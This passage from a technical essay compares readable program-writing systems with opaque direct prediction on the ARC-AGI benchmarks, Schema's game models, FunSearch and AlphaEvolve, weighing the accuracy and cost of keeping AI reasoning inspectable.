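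His system uses xAI's Grok 4 to write 30 sets of instructions for each puzzle. Other copies of Grok 4 then follow each set on the demonstration inputs, and the system scores the set by how many outputs, or how many cells, are correct. If no set is perfect, Grok 4 revises each of the five best after seeing where its outputs went wrong. If that fails too, Grok 4 reads the five best together and writes five new sets to try to combine their strengths. But on many puzzles, showing the model more than two sets at once exceeded its token limit, and the extra material sometimes made its reasoning worse.

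The system scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 per task and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, where the best language models scored 16% at the time. Berman calculated that it was 25 times as efficient as o3-preview, using an estimate of $200 per task for o3-preview. If o3-preview cost $27 per task, the system was about three times as efficient.

Grok 4 by itself scored about 68% on ARC-AGI-1 for about $1, according to The Decoder. Berman's search therefore added about 12 points for eight times the money.

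Pang's system builds on Berman's first one and evolves Python functions with the same model, Grok 4, so comparing it with Berman's English system shows what the change of language contributed. The English system scored 3.4 points higher than Pang's 26% on ARC-AGI-2, a difference of about four puzzles out of 120, which could easily be chance. On ARC-AGI-1 it scored 2.5 points higher and cost more than three times as much.

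*Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026), from the AI company Imbue, describes a system that solved 95% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks by writing Python. Python can therefore express the rules of nearly all those tasks, and Grok 4 may have been too weak to write the programs they needed. Imbue also tried evolving English instructions without code, but accuracy did not improve significantly and the cost of running the model rose sharply.

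### A rule that people can read but a computer can't run

English instructions are still easier to inspect than a bare grid. A person who doesn't know Python can read the rule, notice a mistake and rewrite a sentence. For a rule about an irregular shape, the English may well be clearer than the code.

English instructions are harder to check than code because a Python function gives the same output every time, whereas a model following instructions may make mistakes. Suppose the model fills each cell correctly 99% of the time. The three demonstration outputs of the blue-and-red puzzle have 108 cells, so even with perfect instructions the model would reproduce all of them only about a third of the time (0.99^108 ≈ 0.34). When an output is wrong, the system can't easily tell whether the instructions were wrong or the model made a mistake following them.

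The opposite error, in which incomplete instructions pass, is worse for a reader. Someone might write "turn each gray cell into a small blue and red pattern", and a capable model might guess that the writer meant a checkerboard. The instructions would then pass without stating the rule. Python runs only what is written, so an incomplete function fails on the first pair.

Checking English instructions also costs far more than checking Python code. In the worst case, Berman's system writes 40 sets of instructions using 36 prompts, and testing every set on three demonstration pairs takes another 120 calls to Grok 4. Running 40 Python functions on three grids each costs almost nothing. The English method also needs a strong model to carry out the instructions. Trelis remarks in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* that the method wasn't possible with models weaker than Grok 4.

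Berman collected more than 100,000 records of reasoning models writing plainly false instructions. A model might reason for 20 minutes, wrongly describe an object as symmetrical, and fail to identify the error even after a correction. A line of Python that compares the object with its mirror image would show whether it is symmetrical.

### Letting the model run code

In a 2026 experiment, giving models a Python interpreter raised their scores on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, went from 6.11% to 26.38%, and GPT-5.2 went from 59.81% to 73.36%. An interpreter lets a model test a guess while it is still reasoning, for example by running a draft rule on the demonstration pairs and checking which cells are wrong.

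A model that scores higher with an interpreter isn't necessarily writing more readable rules. It may use code only to count cells or check a symmetry, then write the answer grid directly.

Imbue's system produces a program for every answer. It starts with a function that returns the input grid unchanged, which a reasoning model rewrites over up to 16 rounds. In each round, the model receives the puzzle, an existing function and the cells that the function got wrong. It describes the rule in English before writing any Python, which Imbue thinks helps it reason about what people would see in the grids. Imbue prompts the model sometimes for a small correction and sometimes for a completely new interpretation, so that the search doesn't settle too early on a wrong idea. A quarter of the time, the model combines three earlier functions instead of revising one.

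Fitting the demonstration pairs counts for 90% of a function's score. The other 10% is meant to account for functions that fit the demonstrations but would fail on the test inputs. In one puzzle, all three demonstration inputs have a red dividing line with a pattern to its left, but one test input has a yellow line that stops short of the edge, and another has a green line with the pattern on its right. A function that looks for red would pass every demonstration and fail both tests. A reasoning model therefore judges whether the function would carry over to the test inputs, and this judgment counts for 7% of the score.

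The last 3% is for simplicity, meaning shorter code with fewer fixed numbers and colours. Imbue found that among functions that fit the demonstrations, simpler ones were slightly more likely to be right. Short code with few special cases is also easier to read, so favouring it helps both accuracy and inspectability.

The table compares Imbue's three results with that of Poetiq's harness for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Imbue, the harness also writes its solutions as code and chooses among them by consensus. The fourth column gives the share of the model's failures that the code search turned into successes.

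| Model and system | Model alone | With code search | Failures removed | Cost per task with search | Set and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, Imbue | 12.1% | 34.0% | 25% | $2.67 | Public, reported by Imbue |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Imbue | 34.0% | 61.4% | 42% | $2.42 | Public, reported by Imbue |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Imbue | 88.1% | 95.1% | 59% | $8.71 | Public, reported by Imbue |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Poetiq | 31% | 54% | 33% | $31 | Semi-private, verified by ARC Prize |

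Imbue's search added 27 points with Gemini 3 Flash but only seven with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Imbue attributes to there being little room left for improvement. The search still removed a larger share of failures for the strongest model than for the other two. This is weak evidence for a trend, since it rests on three models and Imbue's own tests. Imbue submitted its system for semi-private testing, but ARC Prize had paused new community submissions.

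### What the search cost compared with the model alone

Poetiq's search multiplied the cost of running the model alone by 38. Poetiq reported a similar improvement for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task. ARC Prize had verified that model alone at 37.6% for $2.20 per task, so the search added about 16 points and multiplied the cost by about 27.

Imbue doesn't give the cost of the models without the search, but its stopping rule allows a rough estimate. The search ends when two functions pass a target score, or after 16 rounds. If one round costs about as much as one direct answer, the search costs two to 16 times as much. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone would then cost $0.54 to $4.36 per task, and Kimi K2.5 $0.17 to $1.34. The true figures could be lower, because a round may produce several functions and the judging model also costs money.

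These multiples measure the extra resources one model uses to become more accurate. The systems that write programs did well against the best available opaque system for a few months.

In late 2025 the best opaque system on ARC-AGI-2 was Gemini 3 Deep Think. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that it scored 45% at $77.16 per task, while Poetiq's system, which wrote programs, scored 54% at $30.57. Poetiq's system was nine points more accurate at 40% of the cost, so choosing it over Deep Think would have required no sacrifice of accuracy or money.

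Imbue's results support the same conclusion. Imbue considers Gemini 3 Flash with code search comparable in score and cost to GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting and Claude Opus 4.6 at a low one. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Imbue's search cost less than the newer version of Deep Think, which scored 84.6% at $13.62. The comparison somewhat favors Imbue because its scores are on the public tasks, while its rivals' scores are on the semi-private ones.

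An opaque system that reasons for a very long time also uses a lot of compute. When both kinds of system use a lot of compute on each puzzle, the one that writes programs has an advantage because testing its candidate programs takes little compute.

### Does the advantage outlast the next model?

Systems that add search to a model have so far rarely kept their lead for long. Berman's Python system led for two weeks before o3-preview passed it. His English system scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, and within months Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% without added search, at $0.81 per task.

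Poetiq announced its 54% score on 20 November 2025, and TechTalks took it as a sign that progress was moving away from simply making models larger. By the start of 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 54.2% by itself, and in February the new Deep Think scored 84.6% at less than half the cost of Poetiq's system.

As far as Imbue knew, its result with Kimi K2.5 was the best from any open model in early 2026. Qwen3.8-27B later scored eight points higher at about a sixth of the cost. It answered directly, without a time limit, and was tested on the semi-private tasks.

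By July, a model without Imbue's search had matched the 95.1% that Imbue reached with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the public tasks. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists that model's results on each public task, and at its highest reasoning setting it solved about 95% of them. The same page gives it 90.4% on the semi-private tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which became generally available the same month, scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, calls its cost per task "negligible" and considers it the most efficient model on the benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) also claims that it beats competing models with fewer tokens and at lower estimated cost, but that claim is about coding and science, and OpenAI sells the model. ARC Prize describes Opus 5 as slightly more expensive than earlier leaders. If "negligible" means a dollar or less, Imbue's system costs at least nine times as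 much as Sol for roughly the same accuracy, so preferring inspectable programs again costs more.

That ratio compares a search built on a model from February with a model from July. A developer can run the search on the newer model too, and better models make the search cheaper. Suppose that each function is right with probability p and that the search stops after two right ones. It then needs 2/p functions on average, which is 20 if p is 0.1 and about 2.2 if p is 0.9. Revision changes these numbers, but Poetiq saw the same effect. With GPT-5.2 it reported 75% on the public tasks at under $8 each, about a quarter of its earlier cost. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports Poetiq's view that the highest reasoning setting was probably cheaper than the one below it because the model reached correct answers sooner.

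With a stronger model, program search therefore adds less accuracy and requires fewer programs. It could raise Sol's score by at most 7.5 points, so few developers would add it to improve accuracy. Someone who wants a readable rule for its own sake would have to generate about two functions per puzzle, plus however many more the harder puzzles need. Nobody has published the total for a model as strong as Sol.

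ARC results may also overstate how quickly direct answers catch up. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning matched the numbers in the grids to the correct ARC colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. It concluded that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data, and believes that this familiarity helps models solve new ARC puzzles by an unknown amount. The familiarity would help a model write programs as well as predict grids. But on unfamiliar kinds of problem, the first direct guess is likely to be worse, and a search that can test its guesses should keep its lead for longer.

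ARC Prize expects the general-purpose part of such searches to move inside commercial models, and the best results on specific tasks to keep depending on specialised knowledge and checks that users add themselves. Moving the search inside a model could leave paying customers with no program to read. Imbue and Poetiq published their code, and anyone who runs Imbue's system gets the winning function along with the grid. A company that runs the same search inside its model could return only the grid.

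## Unfamiliar games: written models of the rules against unreadable memory

Solving a static puzzle takes little memory, because all the evidence is available from the start. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. A game can take hundreds of moves, so a system has to remember what it learns between moves. It can write the rules down as a program, keep notes in ordinary text, or store its reasoning in a form that outsiders can't read. The interpretability tax on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore largely the performance lost by requiring this memory to be readable.

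### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to seven actions. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. In the game LS20, for example, the player carries a symbol that has to match a target. Touching certain markers rotates the symbol or changes its colour, and the player has to refuel before its energy runs out. Each of the 25 public games has six to ten levels of increasing difficulty.

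ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a controlled study of 458 participants. People who had never seen the games solved all 135, including the 110 that aren't public. At launch the best AI model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with a person. For each level the system completes,

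level score = (human actions / system's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player took 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more.

Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes trial and error inside the game, but computing outside the game carries no penalty. A system can think for an hour or simulate a million moves on its own machine before it acts. This suits program-writing systems, which can do most of their trial and error in a simulator they have written. A high score may therefore come with a large computing bill that the score doesn't reflect.

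### How Schema writes down a game

Schema is a harness in which a language model writes the game's mechanism as a program and uses that program to play. Its developers announced it in July 2026, and Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, explain how it works. The program P predicts what each action will do:

(predicted next screen, z′) = P(z, current screen, action).

Here z stores the information that the program needs but the screen doesn't show, and z′ is its updated value. In LS20, z might include which refuelling stations the player has already used.

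The system repeats four steps:

1. The model writes or revises P. One part of the program identifies the objects on the screen, and another states what each action does to them.
2. The harness replays every recorded move through P and lists the predictions that were wrong.
3. The model chooses a target, such as winning the level or reaching a marker it doesn't yet understand. A standard search method then looks for a sequence of moves that reaches the target inside P, without using any real moves.
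4. The harness carries out the plan one move at a time and compares each prediction with the real screen. At the first mismatch it cancels the rest of the plan and returns the result to the model.

On the third level of LS20, for example, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but a marker turned it blue. The mismatch stopped the plan and showed the model which rule was missing. As long as the predictions are right, the harness can keep playing without calling the model, which saves money.

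The recorded moves replace demonstration pairs, except that the system chooses which examples to collect. A reader can also compare versions of the program to see what the system learned on each level. *Tycho* describes a run in which the system kept one program per game and revised it as new rules appeared. In a game about translating strings of symbols, it added translation in several steps at level 4 and panels that the player can edit at level 5.

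### The fallback rule

In July the developers reported 98.98% on the public games with Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both scores relied on a fallback rule in which a weaker model or setting played every game first, a stronger one replayed any game that scored below 80%, and the higher score counted. According to *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), the Claude result combined 14 games played by Opus 4.8 with 11 by Fable 5, and the Sol result combined 16 games at extra-high reasoning effort with nine at maximum.

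Keeping the better of two scores can only raise the total, so the July figures are hard to compare with single runs. In September, Zeng and colleagues reported results for each setting separately. Fable 5 scored 99.2% and Opus 4.8 scored 86.1%, while Sol scored 96.7% at maximum effort and 91.8% at extra-high. In both pairs, the stronger setting alone scored slightly higher than the July combination. The fallback rule therefore seems to have saved computing without inflating Schema's scores.

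The same models scored between 45% and 62% in Claude Code and Codex, their makers' usual coding tools, which also let a model keep notes and run code. With Fable 5, Schema won all 25 games and used 57% as many actions as the human baseline.

### Programs compared with prose

Schema differs from ordinary coding tools in several ways, so Zeng and colleagues removed its parts one at a time. They used Opus 4.8 on the ten games that take people the most actions. The full system scored 72.9%, and replacing the program with a prose description lowered this to 58.8%. One level requires moving and rotating pieces so that their connectors pair up. The prose version kept going back over the connection rules and needed 1,219 actions, while the full system used its program to try out arrangements internally and needed 279.

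Removing the checks on the program did similar damage. Without the replay of past moves, the score was 62.3%. In a game about mirrors, one unchecked revision improved predictions on the current level but made the program's rules wrong for earlier levels, so agreement with the recorded moves fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. Without the check on each prediction during play, the score was 52.4%, lower than with prose. In LS20, that version treated a single-use refuelling station as reusable and continued for 42 moves after the first wrong prediction, until it ran out of energy.

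A larger comparison found less benefit from programs. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?*, gave the same coding agent four sets of instructions. The first required a text description of the rules, and the second also required a program. The third added regular prompts to simplify the program. The fourth also supplied templates and checking tools, and required the program to reproduce every recorded screen exactly. The agent could run Python at any time in all four versions. The table gives the scores for each version on the 25 public games.

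| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Text and program | With simplification | With simplification and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

Requiring a program without the other measures lowered the score in three of the four settings. The version with checking always scored highest, beating text alone by 2 to 13 points, but it also used substantially more computing. Rodionov ran each combination only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

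In both studies, an unchecked program is no better than prose, and most of the benefit comes from running the program against the record. Even that benefit becomes small when the model is strong enough. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, Rodionov's text version completed every public level and used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The checked version scored about 99% and also completed every level at a lower effort setting.

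The text file wasn't the agent's only memory, though. Each agent, including the versions with programs, normally continued a single conversation throughout a game, so it could remember things it had never put in the file. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, which checked people's and AI agents' records for 354 game mechanisms, makes the related point that an agent may know a rule without ever stating it.

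### Known games and unfamiliar ones

All these scores come from the public games, which anyone can study while building a harness, so they can greatly overstate how well a system plays unfamiliar ones. The Decoder reports that in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

Schema is less likely to fail this way because the model writes each game's rules during play. It also won all 21 public games of DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, which suggests that its design is useful beyond ARC-AGI-3. But its developers could see the public ARC-AGI-3 games while they worked on it, so a score on hidden games would be much stronger evidence.

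Newer models may also have been trained on similar games. GPT-5.6 Sol was released after the public games, and Rodionov hid every reference to ARC from his agents to make them less likely to recognise the benchmark. His early harnesses had revealed enough information for an agent to work out which game it was playing. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes tests of Claude Opus 5 on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below the older Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

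The ARC-AGI-3 contest on Kaggle avoids much of this problem by using hidden games. The Duck, an agent from Tufa Labs, won the first interim prize, which covered entries up to the end of June 2026. According to ARC Prize, The Duck runs a small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, that plays by writing and running short pieces of Python. The harness stores the game state in Python variables and lets the model view the board as an image, as text or one region at a time. When the conversation gets too long, the harness deletes the oldest messages. Tufa Labs found that the model played worse when given hand-made tools.

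The second- and third-place entries had a model look at the board and choose actions directly, without writing code. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs later won the full ARC-AGI-3 contest in December with 72.56%. If its final entry still worked like The Duck, a system that writes code won a contest that did not reward readability. The year before, NVARC's direct predictor had kept such a system from winning on ARC-AGI-2.

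However, a reader can learn less from the Duck's code than from Schema's. The Duck can write a few lines to decide the next move and then discard them, so it may never produce a single program that describes how the game works.

### What a written program costs

Zeng and colleagues compared the cost of running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on DiG-bench in a basic harness and in Schema. In one DiG-bench game, the player asks whether chosen strings of characters satisfy a hidden rule, then has to classify new strings, losing a life for each mistake. Astra cost about $4.00 per completed level in the basic harness and about $3.40 in Schema. Schema cost more on the early levels but less on levels 9 to 14, counting only levels that both systems completed. One would expect this pattern if writing the program is a one-time cost and Astra then reuses it.

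Schema also won more games. At medium effort, it won 19 of 21, while the basic harness won 11. At maximum effort, Schema won all 21 and the basic harness won 19. On this benchmark, the inspectable system was more accurate and about 15% cheaper.

Other readable kinds of memory may be even cheaper. The developers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, keep a complete log of the game outside the model, which looks up the parts it needs. They cite research in which Schema and another specialised harness used 4.2 to 5.8 times as many billed tokens as this method for similar scores. The developers have a product to promote, but the approach has independent support. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the contest's paper track with a system that uses code to search a full history.

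A log records what happened but doesn't include the rules. The Strands agent wrote 734 scripts over 25 games, or about 29 per game, and a reader would have to work out the rules from those scripts. The extra tokens Schema uses are therefore part of what it takes to have the rules together in one tested program.

That price has fallen quickly. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists self-reported costs for playing all 25 public games. In May 2026, DreamTeam, a group of six agents that build a shared program of each game, scored 38.1% for $18,000. In July, Rodionov's program-writing agent scored 99.0% for $400, or $16 per game. Other users may pay more, because Rodionov ran his experiments on flat-rate subscriptions. In a preliminary test, paying by the token cost about five times what he had projected from his subscription runs, but five times the reported cost would still be only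 $80 per game.

### GPT-6 Astra with and without readable notes

The clearest evidence on how much performance is lost by keeping memory readable comes from a test of Astra that did not require it to write a program. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its results on the semi-private games in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests in a form people cannot read, and compacts long conversations to make room.

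| Reasoning effort | Notes the model chose to keep | Opaque reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| Extra-high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |

More reasoning made the test cheaper, because Astra finished the games in fewer actions, which took fewer requests. Relying on notes cost 1.5 times as much at maximum effort and scored 36 points lower. At medium effort, it cost 2.5 times as much and scored 60 points lower. The costs can't be compared at equal accuracy, because none of the runs with notes came near 98%.

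The two harnesses differ in more than readability, so the large gap between their results may not show how much performance is lost by requiring memory that people can read. The opaque harness keeps the model's reasoning, whereas the other discards everything the model didn't put in its notes. A person playing from a page of notes they didn't remember writing would also do worse than someone with a normal memory, but the readability of the notes wouldn't be the reason.

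The second harness also compacts the conversation, and it is unclear how much of the gain comes from this. An earlier OpenAI test has the same problem, because OpenAI turned on preserved reasoning and compaction together. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness and 38.3% with both turned on.

A cleaner experiment would preserve the same reasoning in both conditions, compact it the same way, and make it readable in only one. OpenAI could presumably run this experiment, but outside testers can't because they never see the reasoning.

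Neither harness required the model to write and test a program, so the gap doesn't measure how much program search lowers scores. Sol scored 96.7% in Schema at maximum effort, compared with 38.3% with opaque reasoning preserved, which suggests that a program can more than make up for the missing memory. Schema's score is on the easier public games, which may explain part of the difference but probably not all 58 points.

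The costs support the same conclusion, though the comparison is rough. If half of the 110 hidden games are in the semi-private set, Astra's cheapest run with opaque memory cost about $315 per game. Rodionov's agent cost $16, or perhaps $80, per game on public games. In this evidence, short notes are the expensive kind of readable memory, and a tested program may cost less than either of Astra's harnesses.

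According to The Decoder, Chollet holds that testers may use general settings available to every customer, but not a harness built for the benchmark. ARC Prize therefore publishes official scores for notes and for opaque reasoning, while agents like Schema appear only among the unverified community results.

### The latest models

By December 2026, Astra's gap had shrunk from 36 points at maximum effort to about 30. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with notes and 100% with preserved reasoning. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%, a gap of almost 48 points.

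Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score with notes, at 81.2%. The best in September was Astra's 62.7%, so models are getting better at playing from readable notes. More of the remaining gap may therefore come from how well a model writes its notes, a skill developers can train. Faisal gives no costs for these runs, so it is unclear from the scores alone whether notes are still the more expensive choice.

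### Reading a model's shorthand

Notes help a reader only if the reader can understand them. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned games into compact symbolic models, with logical rules for the mechanics and its own shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. ARC Prize calls this shorthand a domain-specific language, but unlike the hand-built languages of earlier ARC systems, it has no manual or interpreter.

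To take an invented example, a model playing LS20 might write "K:o>b@R; G=b". Someone who had watched the game could probably guess that the key turns from orange to blue at the rotator and that the goal needs a blue key. But they couldn't tell from the note whether "@R" means touching the rotator or standing next to it, or whether a second touch turns the key back to orange. A Python program has to specify both to predict the next screen.

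Conventional notation is easier to check. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. If a mirror is at column m, a cell at column x reflects to column 2m − x, so with a mirror at column 30, a cell at column 22 reflects to column 38. A reader can test such an equation against a recorded screen.

Private shorthand could be tested in a similar way. A second model, shown only the notes, could translate them into Python, and a harness could replay the recorded moves through the program. If the program reproduced every move, that would show the notes contained the rules. A model that also saw the recording could fill in missing rules itself, just as Grok 4 could produce the right grid from vague instructions.

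A failed translation would be harder to interpret, since the notes might be wrong, incomplete or hard to decode. The test also covers only what the model writes down. When a harness also preserves opaque reasoning, the model can keep the rules there and has less need to put them in its notes.

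## Programs found once and run many times: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Schema can reuse its program of a game from one level to the next, but a solver runs its program for a static ARC puzzle on only one or two test inputs and then discards it. All the computation spent on the search therefore yields only one or two answers. This makes ARC close to the worst case for program search, and the overhead measured there is likely to be too high an estimate for any job that repeats.

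### The break-even point

Let S be the cost of the search, d the cost of one direct prediction and r the cost of running the finished program once. Over n uses, the program costs S + nr and direct prediction costs nd, so the program is cheaper when

n > S / (d − r).

Suppose a search costs $3, each direct prediction costs $0.20, and the program it finds costs almost nothing to run. The two methods break even at 3 / 0.20 = 15 uses. For a puzzle with one test input, the search costs 15 times as much as direct prediction. For 1,000 inputs that follow the same rule, the search still costs $3, while direct prediction costs $200.

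The break-even point also depends on the running cost r. If each run of the program cost $0.15, breaking even would take 60 uses, and at $0.20 the search would never pay for itself. Berman's English instructions have this problem because a model has to carry them out every time.

In *Compiled AI* (2026), a language model uses 9,600 tokens to write a program for an office workflow, and the program then runs without the model. Handling each transaction with the model directly takes 552 tokens, so the program breaks even after about 17 transactions. At a million transactions a month, the paper reports total costs of $555 with the program and $22,000 without it, each including $500 for servers. If the model's tokens cost a tenth as much, the ratio between the totals would fall from 40 to about five.

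The saving also grows with the number of steps. *Agentic Compilation* (2026) considers web tasks in which a model normally reads the page before every action. Running a ten-step task 500 times takes 5,000 model calls that way, but only one if the model writes the whole procedure in advance.

Reuse also spreads the cost of inspection. An hour of a programmer's time at $100 would cost far more than the $3 search for a single puzzle, but over a million uses it adds a hundredth of a cent to each. Inspection is also more valuable for a reused program, because a mistake would recur in every use. The automatic security check in *Compiled AI* missed five of 20 vulnerable test programs.

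### FunSearch: two million programs for about $1,000

Google DeepMind's FunSearch looked for programs worth keeping. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe the procedure:

1. A person writes an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate, and a skeleton program with one function left to improve. At the start, this function can simply return zero.
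2. FunSearch picks two earlier versions of the function from its database, favouring high scores and short code, and shows them to a language model in order of score.
3. The model writes what it takes to be the next version.
4. The evaluator runs the new version. FunSearch discards it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid result, and otherwise stores it with its score.

The database holds several separate populations, so one early success doesn't take over the whole search. From time to time, FunSearch deletes the worst half of these populations and restarts them with the best programs from the others.

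For FunSearch, Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast language model over a better but slower one and drew about a million samples. One of their problems was to find the largest cap set, a collection of points in an n-dimensional grid with three positions per dimension, no three of them in a line. The largest known set in eight dimensions had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

A search that generates two million programs takes two days on 15 graphics processors and five ordinary servers. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* estimates its cost at $800 to $1,400, or less than a tenth of a cent per program. Only four of 140 runs found the 512-point set, so if each run cost about that much, each success cost $28,000 to $49,000 on average.

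A program that builds a cap set needs to run only once, so reuse can't justify the effort of finding it. But reading a program helped in a related problem, where the researchers noticed that a successful function treated its 12 coordinates as four groups of three. They then restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry, which let them solve a larger case that FunSearch had failed to solve without the restriction. This produced the largest improvement in 20 years to a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow. One of the solutions contains 237,984 vectors, and if a direct search had returned them as a list, the researchers would have had little they could interpret.

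FunSearch also produced rules for online bin packing, where each item must go into a bin before the next one arrives. The usual "best fit" rule puts an item in the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch's rule does so only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise leaves a gap large enough to use later. On simulated sets of 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while FunSearch's rule exceeded that minimum by 0.03%. All ten runs of the search produced rules that beat the standard ones. A company could run such a program on every item it packs.

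### AlphaEvolve: fewer samples, larger programs

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. The user again supplies an evaluator and a starting program, and marks the parts that may change. AlphaEvolve selects a parent program and some others for inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores and any background material. A language model proposes an edit by quoting a passage of code and giving its replacement. The system applies the edit, scores the new program and stores it.

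FunSearch needed millions of samples to evolve functions of 10 to 20 lines. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and can change whole files of several hundred lines. They used two Gemini models, a fast one for most proposals and a stronger one for occasional better ideas. AlphaEvolve performed better with stronger models, while FunSearch had not benefited from larger ones.

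Because AlphaEvolve needs fewer samples, it can use a slower evaluator. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours testing one candidate. At that rate, testing 2,000 candidates takes 200,000 hours, which would cost $8,000 on processors at an assumed $0.04 an hour and $500,000 on accelerators at $2.50. AlphaEvolve reduces this cost by giving programs easy tests first and dropping those that do badly. Even so, testing the programs can cost far more than writing them, unlike on ARC, where writing them costs more.

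### The rule that schedules Google's data centres

Google's Borg system assigns computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of processor capacity while it still has free memory, no further job can use that memory. An early version of AlphaEvolve searched for a function that scores machines so that fewer resources are stranded this way.

The function that it found fits on one line. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. Then

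score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. Take a job that needs two processors and 8 GB of memory. On a machine with four processors and 16 GB free, c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with four processors and 64 GB free, m falls to 0.125 and the score is −4.9. Borg would choose the first machine, where the job uses both resources evenly.

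A reader can see without running this line that the two ratios penalise imbalance and that the terms c and m favour emptier machines. The reader can also see that a job requesting no processor capacity would cause a division by zero, unless Borg handles such jobs separately. The original code calls c and m "residuals", though they measure what the job takes rather than what it leaves.

Google tested candidates in a simulator of its data centres, using past workloads, and then checked the winner on recent workloads that the search had not used. The function only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable, so a bad score could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine unable to run it. After deploying the function everywhere, Google measured an average saving of 0.7% of its computing resources. Google DeepMind (2025) says the function had been in production for more than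 a year by then.

If a company spends $10 billion a year on its data centres, a saving of 0.7% is worth $70 million a year, or about $190,000 a day. A search that cost $1 million would then pay for itself in less than a week. The $10 billion and $1 million figures are invented, but the search could cost many times more and still pay for itself.

Google had also considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to make the same decisions by trial and error. The computation used to train a network is also spread over many uses, so reuse alone doesn't explain why Google preferred code. Novikov and colleagues say the code performed better, though they don't give the network's score alongside this claim. They also name four other advantages of using code in this system, which Google describes as mission-critical: interpretability, debuggability, predictability and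 ease of deployment. Because Google didn't have to sacrifice performance to get these advantages, its choice doesn't show how much performance it would have given up for readability.

### Other deployments, and who has checked them

AlphaEvolve also found a rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit Google's chips. Novikov and colleagues report that this made the operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The search took days, compared with months for engineers working by hand.

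In chip design, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit. It wrote the change in Verilog, the language hardware engineers use, which Novikov and colleagues say helped the engineers trust it. Standard software used later in the design process independently found the same improvement.

A third project shows that not all code is easy to read. AlphaEvolve sped up part of a transformer by 32% by editing compiler-generated code in a format that people use for debugging and don't normally write in. Human experts still confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input, but this is much harder than reading the scheduling rule.

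All of these savings are Google's own figures, including the 0.7%, which Google Cloud repeats. Outsiders have neither the workloads nor the simulator needed to check them. But Google published the constructions behind the mathematical results, so anyone can verify, for example, that AlphaEvolve's method multiplies two 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best.

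### Searches with a few hundred samples or fewer

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, set out to reduce the number of samples further. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) report in *ShinkaEvolve* that their system used 150 samples to beat AlphaEvolve's solution to a packing problem. The problem is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

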